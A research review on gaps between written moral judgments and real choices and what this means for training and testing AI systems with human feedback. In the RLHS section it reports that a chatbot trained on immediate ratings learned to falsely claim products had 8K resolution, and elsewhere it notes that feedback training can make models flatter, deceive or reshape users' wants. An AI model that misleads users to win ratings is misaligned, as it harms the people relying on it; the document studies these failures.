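The most important assumption is that the paired sample represents the population. The method uses only the people in that sample to measure the gap between written and real choices, so if their gap is unusual, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many others fill in the survey.

People who agree to face a real dilemma may well be unusual. In the mouse experiment, 16 of the 208 students never made the decision. Of those who did, 84% pressed the button, but the share would have been about 77% if the other 16 had all decided not to press it and 85% if they had all pressed it. A few missing people can therefore matter more than any information the written answers add. Researchers can check whether those who dropped out gave different written answers, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of mismatch between the two samples.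 But neither helps if people drop out for reasons that their written answers don't reflect.

The formulas also assume that people respond independently and that researchers didn't use the paired sample to build the prediction they then correct. Researchers can estimate λ from the paired sample if it is large, but with 30 people the estimate would be quite uncertain.

When the same people answer a written question and then face the real choice, their written answer may change what they choose. Influence in the other direction seems to have occurred in Patil's experiment, where acting out a dilemma affected later written answers. A delay of a week or two makes such effects less likely. Researchers could also have some people make the real choice without seeing the questionnaire and compare their choices with those of people who answered it first.

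A correction for the average doesn't automatically correct the effect of a factor. To estimate how much less willing people are to push someone than to throw a switch, a researcher needs a paired sample that includes both cases in the realistic format. The researcher can then correct the difference between the written answers to the two cases in the same way as an average.

The experiment with children's meals shows that a correction taken from one kind of decision can make the forecast for another less accurate. Adding the 18-point shift from the mouse experiment to the 91% that Colman and colleagues report for British participants' written answers gives an impossible 109%. Applying the shift to the odds instead gives 96%, which is possible but further than the uncorrected 91% from the 80% who actually acted.

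## Which response should guide an AI system

Correcting a written survey with real choices gives a better estimate of what people would do. That is enough for a forecast, but not for a developer deciding how an AI system should act, because people don't always do what they think they should. In FeldmanHall's experiment, people kept far more money while a stranger got electric shocks than readers of the scenario said they would. This difference doesn't show which response should guide an assistant that manages someone's money.

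### The case for written judgments

Moral philosophers have a similar problem, since they test principles against people's judgments and some judgments are poor evidence. John Rawls set conditions for which judgments to use in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), and called those that qualify *considered judgments*. The person judging must be safe from any foreseeable consequences of the verdict and have nothing to gain from it, because fear and partiality interfere with justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls's later version also excludes judgments that people make while scared or upset.

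Someone who reads a vignette at a desk easily meets these conditions. FeldmanHall's participants did not, because they could take home up to £200. People on the virtual footbridge had nothing to gain, but they reported more anxiety and confusion than readers did.

Other conditions on Rawls's 1951 list count against vignettes. Rawls accepted only judgments about actual conflicts of interest, which excludes every hypothetical case. He also preferred cases from ordinary life and required a careful inquiry into the facts in which everyone concerned could present their side. Competent judges, meaning reasonable and informed people who can imagine others' interests, must mostly agree about similar cases. Footbridge probably fails this condition too, since only 51% of Awad's volunteers endorsed the sacrifice, although nobody had checked whether the volunteers were competent judges in Rawls's sense.

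The study in which participants chose who would get a shock meets more of these conditions than a trolley vignette does. The shocks were real and participants gained nothing from either choice, so a realistic situation doesn't have to involve self-interest. Someone who settles a real dispute between strangers, after hearing from all of them, would come closer to Rawls's ideal than someone reading a vignette or someone tempted by £200.

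Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended written dilemmas on different grounds in their commentary on the mouse experiment. Most people will rarely or never have to decide whom to sacrifice, but they constantly judge other people's decisions and use those judgments to choose friends and politicians. Hypothetical cases can reveal what people think their community's moral rules are and should be, even if they wouldn't follow those rules themselves. For example, people tend to think badly of someone who chooses a sacrifice, although the mouse experiment suggests that many of them would make the same choice.

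This argument applies well to AI systems, because most people will judge what a self-driving car did and never have to decide in its place. A car that did what most drivers would do could still outrage people. This supports asking people for their judgments, but it doesn't support asking in writing. Many people will see a crash on video, and the ethicists in Cecchini's study gave a driver's character much more weight on film than in text.

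### The case for realistic responses

People in a situation often know things that a vignette leaves out, such as whether the workers on the track have room to jump clear. Rawls thought that someone who lacked the relevant facts could reach a just decision only by chance. He also wanted judges to know the interests at stake from their own experience or, if they couldn't, to imagine them carefully. FeldmanHall's participants had felt a sample shock, whereas people who read the vignette had to imagine one.

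Real choices also require people to give something up. A reader who says they would give up all £20 to spare a stranger loses nothing by saying so, so the answer is weak evidence of how much they care. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result a *revealed preference*. But having real money at stake tempts people to be selfish, even as it makes a generous choice more convincing. Such choices are therefore better evidence of how much people value something than of what they think is right.

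Behavior is also hard to interpret. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people make systematic mistakes, so anyone who infers values from choices needs to know which choices are mistakes. FeldmanHall's participants might have been content to keep the money, or they might have thought they should have paid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people reason sensibly within the limits of their time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions that follow longer thought. By that standard, a push made within ten seconds and a hasty answer to a questionnaire should both count for little.

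People probably find it harder to make themselves look good when they have to act on their answers. Still, participants in laboratory experiments know that researchers are studying them, and even in virtual reality, students who tended to give socially desirable answers made slightly different choices from other students. Written answers aren't always flattering, since the forecasters in Teper's study predicted more cheating than took place.

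### Three gaps with different verdicts

When people let someone else's shocks continue so they could keep money, their behavior looks like weakness, and the written answer seems the better guide. Rawls wanted to exclude just this kind of personal motive, and an assistant that copied the behavior would let strangers suffer for its user's profit.

But people kept about as much when the money was imaginary, which weakens this verdict. If the sample shock showed them that the pain was milder than readers imagined, they knew something relevant that the readers didn't. The readers could still be right that profit doesn't justify hurting someone, but their judgments would be a poor guide to how much money to give up to prevent a mild shock.

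In the study with human volunteers, some participants changed their second choice to spread the shocks more evenly, though they had nothing to gain by it. They were responding to who had already suffered, a moral consideration that standard vignettes leave out, so the realistic response is the better guide for an AI system.

Once researchers know about this reason, they could add a sentence to the vignette saying who got the last shock and see whether readers then spread the harm too. If readers do, the original vignette was just incomplete. If they don't, seeing someone in pain has an effect that reading the sentence doesn't, and it would still be unclear whether that effect is moral insight or a bias toward whoever is in view.

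When two responses differ only because of a change in camera angle or wording, neither has clear authority. Suppose viewers blame a driver more when a film shows a collision from a child's height than when it shows the same collision from a bridge. Neither group has learned a moral reason that the other lacks, and no camera position is neutral.

Some effects of wording are easier to deal with. Many of Shou's readers apparently took "will" to mean "probably will", which a clearer text could correct. If a difference remains when the facts are clear, a developer could treat it as a margin of uncertainty. For instance, if people prefer one driver on film and the other in text, the system shouldn't rank the two drivers based on either format.

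### Asking which influences people endorse

The verdicts on these gaps depend on whether people would want their responses to change for the reason that they did. Researchers could ask them directly:

1. Vary one feature of the situation at a time to find out what changes responses.
2. Tell people what the feature does, and that it probably affects them too.
3. Ask whether it should count, both in their own decisions and in those of an AI system acting for them.

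People would presumably say that earlier shocks, but not the camera angle, should affect their response. They might also say that the weight they give a stranger's pain shouldn't depend on how much money they can make from it. A developer could then use the response that depends on influences people endorse, and treat the matter as unsettled if neither response does.

This procedure resembles *reflective equilibrium*, the method in which Rawls used considered judgments. People compare their judgments with general principles and revise both until the two agree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the initial judgments remain open to revision. Learning what caused a judgment can be a reason to revise it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments of this type, which challenge people's values by appealing to the evolutionary origins of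 those values.

None of the experiments comparing formats asked participants this question. Terbeck's interviews came closest, since some people who had pushed the virtual man thought they had chosen wrongly. But they were judging the choice itself, and people can regret a choice without knowing why they made it.

#### Reflection also depends on the format

The way someone presents a case can also affect what people endorse on reflection. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith imagines an AI system that knows a person will give one answer if it presents a question one way and a different answer if it presents it another way. The system can't settle the matter by asking, because its choice of presentation determines the answer. Carlsmith adds that different people may reflect in different ways and reach different conclusions.

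The procedure may also favor written judgments, because thinking calmly about a description of one's own behavior is a lot like answering a vignette. People who have just been through the situation might reflect differently. There is a hint of this in Patil's experiment, where people who acted out the dilemmas first tended to give the same answers on paper.

Researchers could therefore ask both groups whether profit should count. If 80% of readers and 75% of people who had done the money task said it shouldn't, a developer could reasonably rely on that answer. If the figures were 80% and 35%, the original gap would have reappeared after reflection.

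#### People may rationalize

People who have made a choice have a motive to defend it. Someone who went home with £100 may decide that the shocks were mild and sincerely endorse having kept the money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention psychological theories according to which the reasons people give for their actions usually justify those actions but didn't cause them.

Thinking harder about a moral dilemma doesn't necessarily lead to a better judgment. Kahane, in the exchange with Conway, argues that people who think hard before accepting a sacrifice may just be overcoming a strong intuition, which doesn't show that they were right to overcome it. Someone could make the same effort to suppress an urge to help after a train wreck, and then walk away.

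Researchers could weaken the motive to rationalize by asking people who never faced the choice, or by asking everyone to pick a rule before they know whether they will get the money or the shocks. But people who never faced the choice also lack the experience that makes realistic responses valuable. Even people who aren't rationalizing can be confident, well informed and badly wrong, so the procedure can show which influences people endorse but not whether they are right to endorse them.

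### Preferences as evidence about standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that an AI system should satisfy either the preferences people show in response to written vignettes or those they show in realistic settings. They criticize what they call the *preferentist* approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. This approach holds that preferences adequately represent people's values and that an aligned system satisfies those preferences.

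In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons. They model a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as how much pain each option causes and how fair it is, then weighs these standards against each other as far as possible, and finally decides.

Changing the format could affect any of these steps. Seeing who has already received a shock can lead people to apply a standard of fairness that readers hadn't. A vivid scene of cruelty can change how much weight people give a standard, and someone in a hurry can push a joystick against their better judgment. These changes would look the same in a record of choices, although only the new concern for fairness is clearly an improvement.

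Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss systems that aim for what people would want if they were better informed or had thought harder. They see this as a partial solution because it works when people change their minds after learning something, but not when their values themselves change, for example because they have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. In that case, their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

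They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. A good assistant, for example, would respect its user's values, admit that some choices are hard, and possibly refuse to harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who rate a chatbot's answers typically judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, not whether they would want those answers as users. Their ratings therefore give developers information about the standard the chatbot is meant to meet.

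A developer who accepts this has to find out what an assistant may do with its user's money when someone else would suffer. FeldmanHall's results from people who read the scenario and from people who faced the real choice are both evidence about which rules people could accept, so the developer doesn't have to decide which group revealed people's true preferences. The person getting the shocks would also have a say, although neither version of the experiment collected that person's view.

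Later work mostly agrees with the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% didn't define or describe values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample probably makes preferences look more dominant than they are in the field, because it includes only papers that cite at least one of four influential works, which are mostly about training models with human feedback. It also ends in 2024, so it can't show whether the criticism has changed anything. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) also describes a tendency to assume that a system aligned with preferences is aligned with values.

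*Positive Alignment* (2026) also replaces preference matching with standards based on a system's role, while keeping preferences as a source of information. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects preference matching too, arguing that training on human feedback often leads models to flatter or deceive people and that it averages away disagreements in people's judgments.

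*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system trained on people's preferences at one point in time keeps following them after its users and the world have changed. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI systems, so a system can win approval by changing what people want. Reflective endorsement carries a similar risk, because an AI system that helped people reflect on their moral responses could steer them toward its own conclusions.

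Negotiating standards doesn't remove the problem of format either, because negotiators have to consider particular cases and will usually read about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people haven't reached an agreement, developers could use standards that people *would* agree to, but any estimate of those standards also depends on how the cases are described. If people see the point of sharing harm only after watching the same person get a second shock, those who negotiate on paper could agree to a rule that doesn't take sharing harm into account.

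## Training AI systems on written moral preferences

Developers usually give an AI system standards of conduct by showing people pieces of text and asking which is better. Training turns the answers into numbers that guide the system's behavior. Those numbers will be wrong if people would answer differently when actually facing the situation described, and if those answers are the better guide.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

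Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a colleague they like has been charging personal trips to the firm. One reply advises reporting the colleague, and another advises talking to him first. A rater reads the user's message (the *prompt*) and both replies, then picks the reply they think is better. The rater has never met the colleague and won't have to follow the advice.

Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them, a program that scores each reply. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. This process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Some developers use direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, but *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that it relies on the same comparisons.

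Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two replies. Sütfeld and colleagues used the same curve to predict which obstacle a driver would hit. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

Developers adjust the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they do this by minimizing the average of

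−ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

A choice to which the model gave a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the total loss, while one to which it gave 10% adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every prediction unchanged.

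### How a format effect changes the reward

The results of the mouse experiment can illustrate what happens when the format matters. On paper, 66% of students said they would press the button, and in the laboratory 84% did. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in reward gives

r_a − r_b = ln(P / (1 − P))

The log-odds of pressing are 0.66 in the written answers and 1.66 in the real choices. A developer who had only the written answers would set the reward for pressing about 1 too low. Increasing the number of raters from 100 to 10,000 would narrow the 95% confidence interval from 0.25–1.08 to 0.62–0.70, but it would not correct this error.

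This is an illustration, since nobody trained an AI system on these answers. It also assumes that the realistic response is the right training target, which is doubtful when people can profit from someone else's pain.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that the usual fitting method recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. That doesn't help here, because the parameters it recovers are the ones behind the written answers. If δ (delta) is the effect of the format, raters' choices follow

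P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b + δ)

When all the data come from one format, δ can't be separated from the reward. Testing the reward model on new comparisons won't expose the problem if those comparisons are also written, because the model would correctly predict that 66% of raters choose to press.

Some format effects cancel out because they change both drivers' scores equally, as would happen if video made viewers a little harsher toward every driver. But viewers in Cecchini's study gave much more weight to the driver's character than readers did, and an effect like that changes which driver scores higher.

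An error in the size of a reward difference doesn't always change what a system does. A system that picks the higher-scoring option would press the button whether the difference was 0.66, as on paper, or 1.66, as in the laboratory. But if pressing also had a drawback, such as damaging equipment, that lowered its reward by 1 in both formats, the difference would be −0.34 on paper and 0.66 in the laboratory. Only the system trained on the laboratory data would then press the button.

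In the footbridge dilemma, the sign of the reward difference changes without any extra drawback. In Francis's first study, 10% of readers said they would push the man and 70% of people wearing the headset pushed him, which gives reward differences of −2.20 and 0.85. The format in which developers collect their data can therefore greatly affect the result, though these figures don't show that a robot should push anyone.

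The effect on the trained system also depends on how hard developers push for a high reward. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, with a strength β (beta). The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives

odds of a over b after training = odds before training × e^((r_a − r_b) / β)

If the original model was equally likely to choose either option and β is 1, the system would press the button 66% of the time after training on the written answers and 84% of the time after training on the real choices. If β is 0.2, which means stronger training, these rates rise to 96% and almost 100%. With strong training, the size of the reward therefore has little effect on a simple choice, but if the reward has the wrong sign, the system will almost always pick the wrong option.

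### What raters see and what they answer

For *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built an early system for making moral decisions from 18 million choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine. Each choice was between two drawings of a self-driving car's crash. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features and used a model much like Bradley–Terry to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature. They then averaged everyone's weights, so that a car could score the possible outcomes in a fraction of a second and choose the highest-scoring one. The car would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle it.

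When there were two possible outcomes, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the visitors' individual models 98.2% of the time. Averaging therefore lost little information, but both results came from the same clicks on a website. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that using such data to test whether a car decides ethically treats survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues argued that a car can use people's combined opinions when nobody agrees on the right principles, and didn't claim to have found the moral facts.

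Other early projects used short descriptions of everyday conduct. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset in 2020. Crowd workers labeled its scenarios, for example by saying whether the narrator had done something clearly wrong. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a system called Delphi on about 1.7 million written moral judgments. In both projects, people judged conduct they had only read about, much as they do in psychologists' vignette studies.

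Newer datasets mostly record what people think of a chatbot's replies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own opening messages, and the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models replied, in about 50 words or fewer. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

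Participants judged answers to questions they had chosen to ask, which is more realistic than judging a stranger's conversation. They had completed a survey about how important it was for an AI model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. Their answers to these general questions were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply.

People's general statements about what they value can differ from their particular choices even when both concern text. They may still have judged their own preferences correctly, since someone who values factual answers may reasonably care less about facts when asking for a poem. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the subject of the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the relationship between statements and choices.

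A larger dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, focused mainly on which replies raters get to choose from. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would prefer a religious reply and others a secular one. A dataset can't show this difference if raters see only secular replies.

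They found that this happens often. When they drew four replies in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies representing "diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Bigman and Gray had found a similar problem with the Moral Machine, which gave visitors no option to treat people equally. A more realistic presentation would not solve this problem, because raters could still choose only from the options they were shown.

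#### Public input to written rules

Some developers also ask the public to help write general rules for their models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method in which people vote on short written statements through Polis, an online platform. The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of plain-language principles, and trained a language model to follow it. In this kind of training, another AI model usually compares replies according to the principles instead of a person, but the comparisons are still between texts.

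For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four replies to every prompt, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good reply. The researchers compared these rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements and put off or rejected other proposed changes.

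OpenAI's staff considered risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as a rule that would allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged replies in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would give them more context and time. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI has since released CoVal, a dataset that pairs value-sensitive prompts with criteria written by the public. These criteria can show why people prefer a reply, while a ranking alone shows only which reply they prefer.

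### Answers that change while the format stays the same

Developers usually ask each rater about a case only once. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that visitors to the Moral Machine might be poorly informed or hasty, but believed that combining people's answers would cancel out much of the resulting noise. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured the noise in people's answers by asking them the same moral questions up to 20 times.

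Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose who should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the positions of the patients and features varied so that people were less likely to recognize the repeats. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analyzed only those who gave at least 300 answers (19 and 52 people).

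When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, individuals gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the four controversial pairs, where participants were more divided, they gave it 86% to 90% of the time. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. Two answers by the same person to the same controversial question differed about one time in five, according to an estimate based on that study's published averages and spreads. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgments about sacrificial dilemmas.

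Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. People changed their answers more often when the patients were nearly tied on their own priorities, as estimated with a Bradley–Terry model. Someone who regards two patients as equally deserving might pick either one on different days without changing their values. But developers learn the most about where a person draws the line from close cases, and those are the cases where answers change most often.

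The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' choices across millions of possible pairs of patients. In the second study, the choices of models from two sessions with the same person matched on 80% of pairs. The choices of models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, matched on 73%. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the single-session models were fitted to only about 60 answers each.

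An artificial participant that followed one fixed rule is a better benchmark. Models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. Fitting models to so few answers could therefore explain more than half of the disagreement between models fitted to the same real person's separate sessions.

Random changes affect a reward model differently from a format effect. Suppose 84% of raters truly prefer an option, but each rater gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. The expected share choosing it is then

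0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.14 = 0.74

and the reward difference falls from 1.66 to about 1.07. More raters won't bring it back to 1.66, but the more popular option still wins. Noothigattu's belief is therefore reasonable if the question is which option most people prefer. If noise shrank the weight of every feature by the same proportion, the car would make the same choices as before. A format effect can push all raters in one direction, and averaging does nothing to remove that.

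The Bradley–Terry model also gives two replies similar scores whenever raters split evenly between them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that raters may split evenly because the replies are equally good or because they would have to think carefully to see which is better. In the second case, the scores can be similar even if one reply would do serious harm later.

### Feedback after the consequences

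A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess where it will lead, and the advice can influence that guess. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues showed how this can teach a chatbot to mislead people. They simulated a shop in which the chatbot knew every product's features but the customer, played by another language model, didn't. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, ask about three models, and then buy one or none. The model playing the customer also rated the service.

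When simulated customers rated the chatbot before learning whether the purchase was suitable, training raised their satisfaction but made them worse off. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then used *hindsight simulation*, in which a language model simulates the customer's purchase and its consequences, and the customer rates the chatbot only after seeing them. The chatbot trained this way correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

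Liang and colleagues also tested the two chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The benefit in the table is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Average benefit | Regret rate |
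|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

These results concern shopping, and both sets of training data came from a language model instead of human raters. Participants in the human test didn't buy anything. They read whether a product was suitable, so the consequence was itself a short written description. Hindsight simulation can give raters facts they lack, but the outcome still doesn't affect them personally.

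Hindsight could also make some moral judgments worse. In Cecchini's study, ethicists rated a driver's conduct in a written scenario almost two points lower if there was a collision. Raters who learn the outcome might similarly penalize good advice that happened to turn out badly. This was unlikely in the simulated shop, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on luck.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed feedback from people using chatbots in their daily lives. Eight participants installed a browser extension that asked them to rate certain conversations. When they later opened an email on a related subject, such as a booking confirmation, the extension asked them to rate the conversation again. The researchers obtained 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair.

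Participants changed their trust rating for the answer in 40 of the 71 pairs, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer applied. Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = .045). This is weak evidence because the ratings came from only eight people, and trust was the only one of the five qualities tested that changed significantly. The emails also didn't prove that participants had acted on the advice.

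Several other papers from 2026 recommend considering the longer term. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* argues that ratings from a single session reward replies that agree with users and make them feel supported, even if the advice harms them later. *Long-term Measurements* calls for datasets that track people's preferences over longer periods.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests that a model could learn from what users do, such as buying a product, returning it or canceling a booking. A user who thanks a chatbot but buys nothing has shown that the advice didn't help. Actions like these may be a good measure of whether shopping advice is useful, but they don't show whether what the user wanted was fair to anyone else.

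### Where the gap is likely to be small or large

The experiments with people suggest how trustworthy written feedback is likely to be for different AI systems. The table lists inferences from those experiments, not measurements of trained systems.

| System | What raters judge | What people later experience | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot explaining a subject or writing a poem | The reply itself | The same reply, also as text | Small |
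| Chatbot giving advice | The reply itself | The reply, then the results of following it | Small at first, possibly large later |
| Agent that spends money or sends messages | A description or record of its actions | Money gone, or a message that someone has received | Large |
| Car or robot | A description, drawing or video | A machine moving near them | Large for some features |

Raters and users do nearly the same thing with an explanation or a poem, since both read it and decide whether it is good. But raters may care less about the subject, which is a reason to let people rate their own conversations, as in PRISM.

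Raters who read about an agent's actions don't bear the real losses those actions can cause. In the experiments with mice and meals, real consequences shifted people's choices in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume that an agent trained on written answers will err in a particular direction. A small sample that pairs written answers with real choices for the kind of decision in question could show the direction of the error.

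How well written preferences work for training vehicles and robots probably varies by feature. In Sütfeld's comparison of words and pictures, the format clearly mattered only for the elderly, so written data may be adequate for some preferences. But someone reading about a robot can't easily imagine how uncomfortable it is to have one pass close by.

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested part of this by training robots on choices that people had made in different formats. They examined how the format affected the trained robots, but didn't use text or moral dilemmas. Thirty-one participants compared 25 pairs of routes that a small wheeled robot could take past a person. Each saw the same pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above, and in a video from the person's point of view.

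Participants made the same choice in virtual reality and in a video about 69% of the time. When their choices differed, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter routes in the videos and to let the robot come closer. In virtual reality, where the robot seemed to share the room with them, they favored routes that left more space.

The 69% agreement rate is hard to interpret because participants never repeated the choices in the same format. If they were about as inconsistent as people choosing between kidney patients, that inconsistency could account for up to 20 of the 31 percentage points of disagreement. Participants' choices in the two videos matched only 67% of the time, so their choices differed no more between virtual reality and video than between the two videos.

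The researchers then fitted a reward model to the choices from each format and used each model to train a robot in simulation. Over 1,000 simulated trips, the robot trained on choices from virtual reality came no closer to the person than 1.33 meters on average. The average closest distance was 1.20 meters for the robot trained on choices from the video from above, and 1.25 meters for one trained without any human choices. The 13-centimeter difference between the two formats is in the direction one would expect from people's choices. But de Heuvel and colleagues report only one trained robot per format, and two robots trained on identical choices could also keep slightly different distances.

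## Testing AI models with written dilemmas

Developers use written dilemmas to test AI models as well as to train them. A good score shows that a model gives good answers, but models now also send emails, change files and spend money for their users, so developers need to know whether those models also act well. Bostyn and colleagues studied the same question in students by comparing their answers to a questionnaire with their choices in a dilemma involving live mice.

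Researchers use two kinds of test. In a *question test*, the model reads about a situation and judges an act, says what it would do or picks an option. In an *agentic test*, the model gets a role, a task and tools, such as commands for reading files or sending messages, and researchers record how it uses them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a minimal agentic test. A scripted history puts the model in a role, time is short, and the model either makes one particular tool call or doesn't. A program can score the result without interpreting prose, and the model can't avoid the decision by presenting both sides.

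Many papers that report a gap between models' values and their actions used only written questions. They count a second written answer as an action, so their results are closer to the difference between judgments and stated choices in written dilemmas than to the difference between written answers and behavior.

### Stated values and written choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in concrete cases. They asked each general question in ten wordings and calculated how far the share of answers favoring a principle shifted in the concrete cases. The average shift was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the questions about moral dilemmas, it was 24 points for GPT-4.1 and 42 for Gemini. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general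 questions, although it did choose sides in concrete cases.

Some of these shifts aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five. When swerving would kill two people, it chose not to swerve, which Gu and colleagues counted as a departure from its utilitarian principle. But the general question was about sacrificing only one person, and someone can accept one death to save five without accepting two.

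Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that each paired a country with a topic. The models then chose between two described actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. A language model wrote the 14,784 action descriptions, and people spot-checked them. The choice contradicted the stated view in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other models in between.

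The headline "alignment rates" make the gap look larger, at 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are F1 scores, which here depend on how well the two answers match for the values a model rejects, and the models rejected only 20–30% of the values. The models' answers conflicted much less often than the 37.5% expected if a model accepted 75% of the values in each task and its two sets of answers were unrelated.

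*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas for an AI system. In one, the system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but reporting this would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. A language model labeled the values behind each option. The researchers ranked 16 values by how often the model being tested chose the options each value supported, much as chess ratings rank players by their wins.

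They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. Privacy ranked 14th in both models' direct answers but first in their choices. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, correlations this small could easily arise by chance, so the rankings appear to be unrelated rather than opposed.

It may also be a mistake to compare a model's choices with its ranking of abstract values. A model could care more about truth than privacy in general, but still protect privacy whenever a small lie would prevent a serious breach. Chen, Yu and Hu (2026) point out in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict* that a decision to share personal data can fit a model's stated wish to help others but contradict its stated concern for privacy, so a score based on either value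 alone is ambiguous.

Chiu and colleagues report that their value rankings also help predict risky behavior, both in the dilemmas and in HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests. The HarmBench result is more informative, because in the dilemmas the same language model labeled both the values and the risks of each option.

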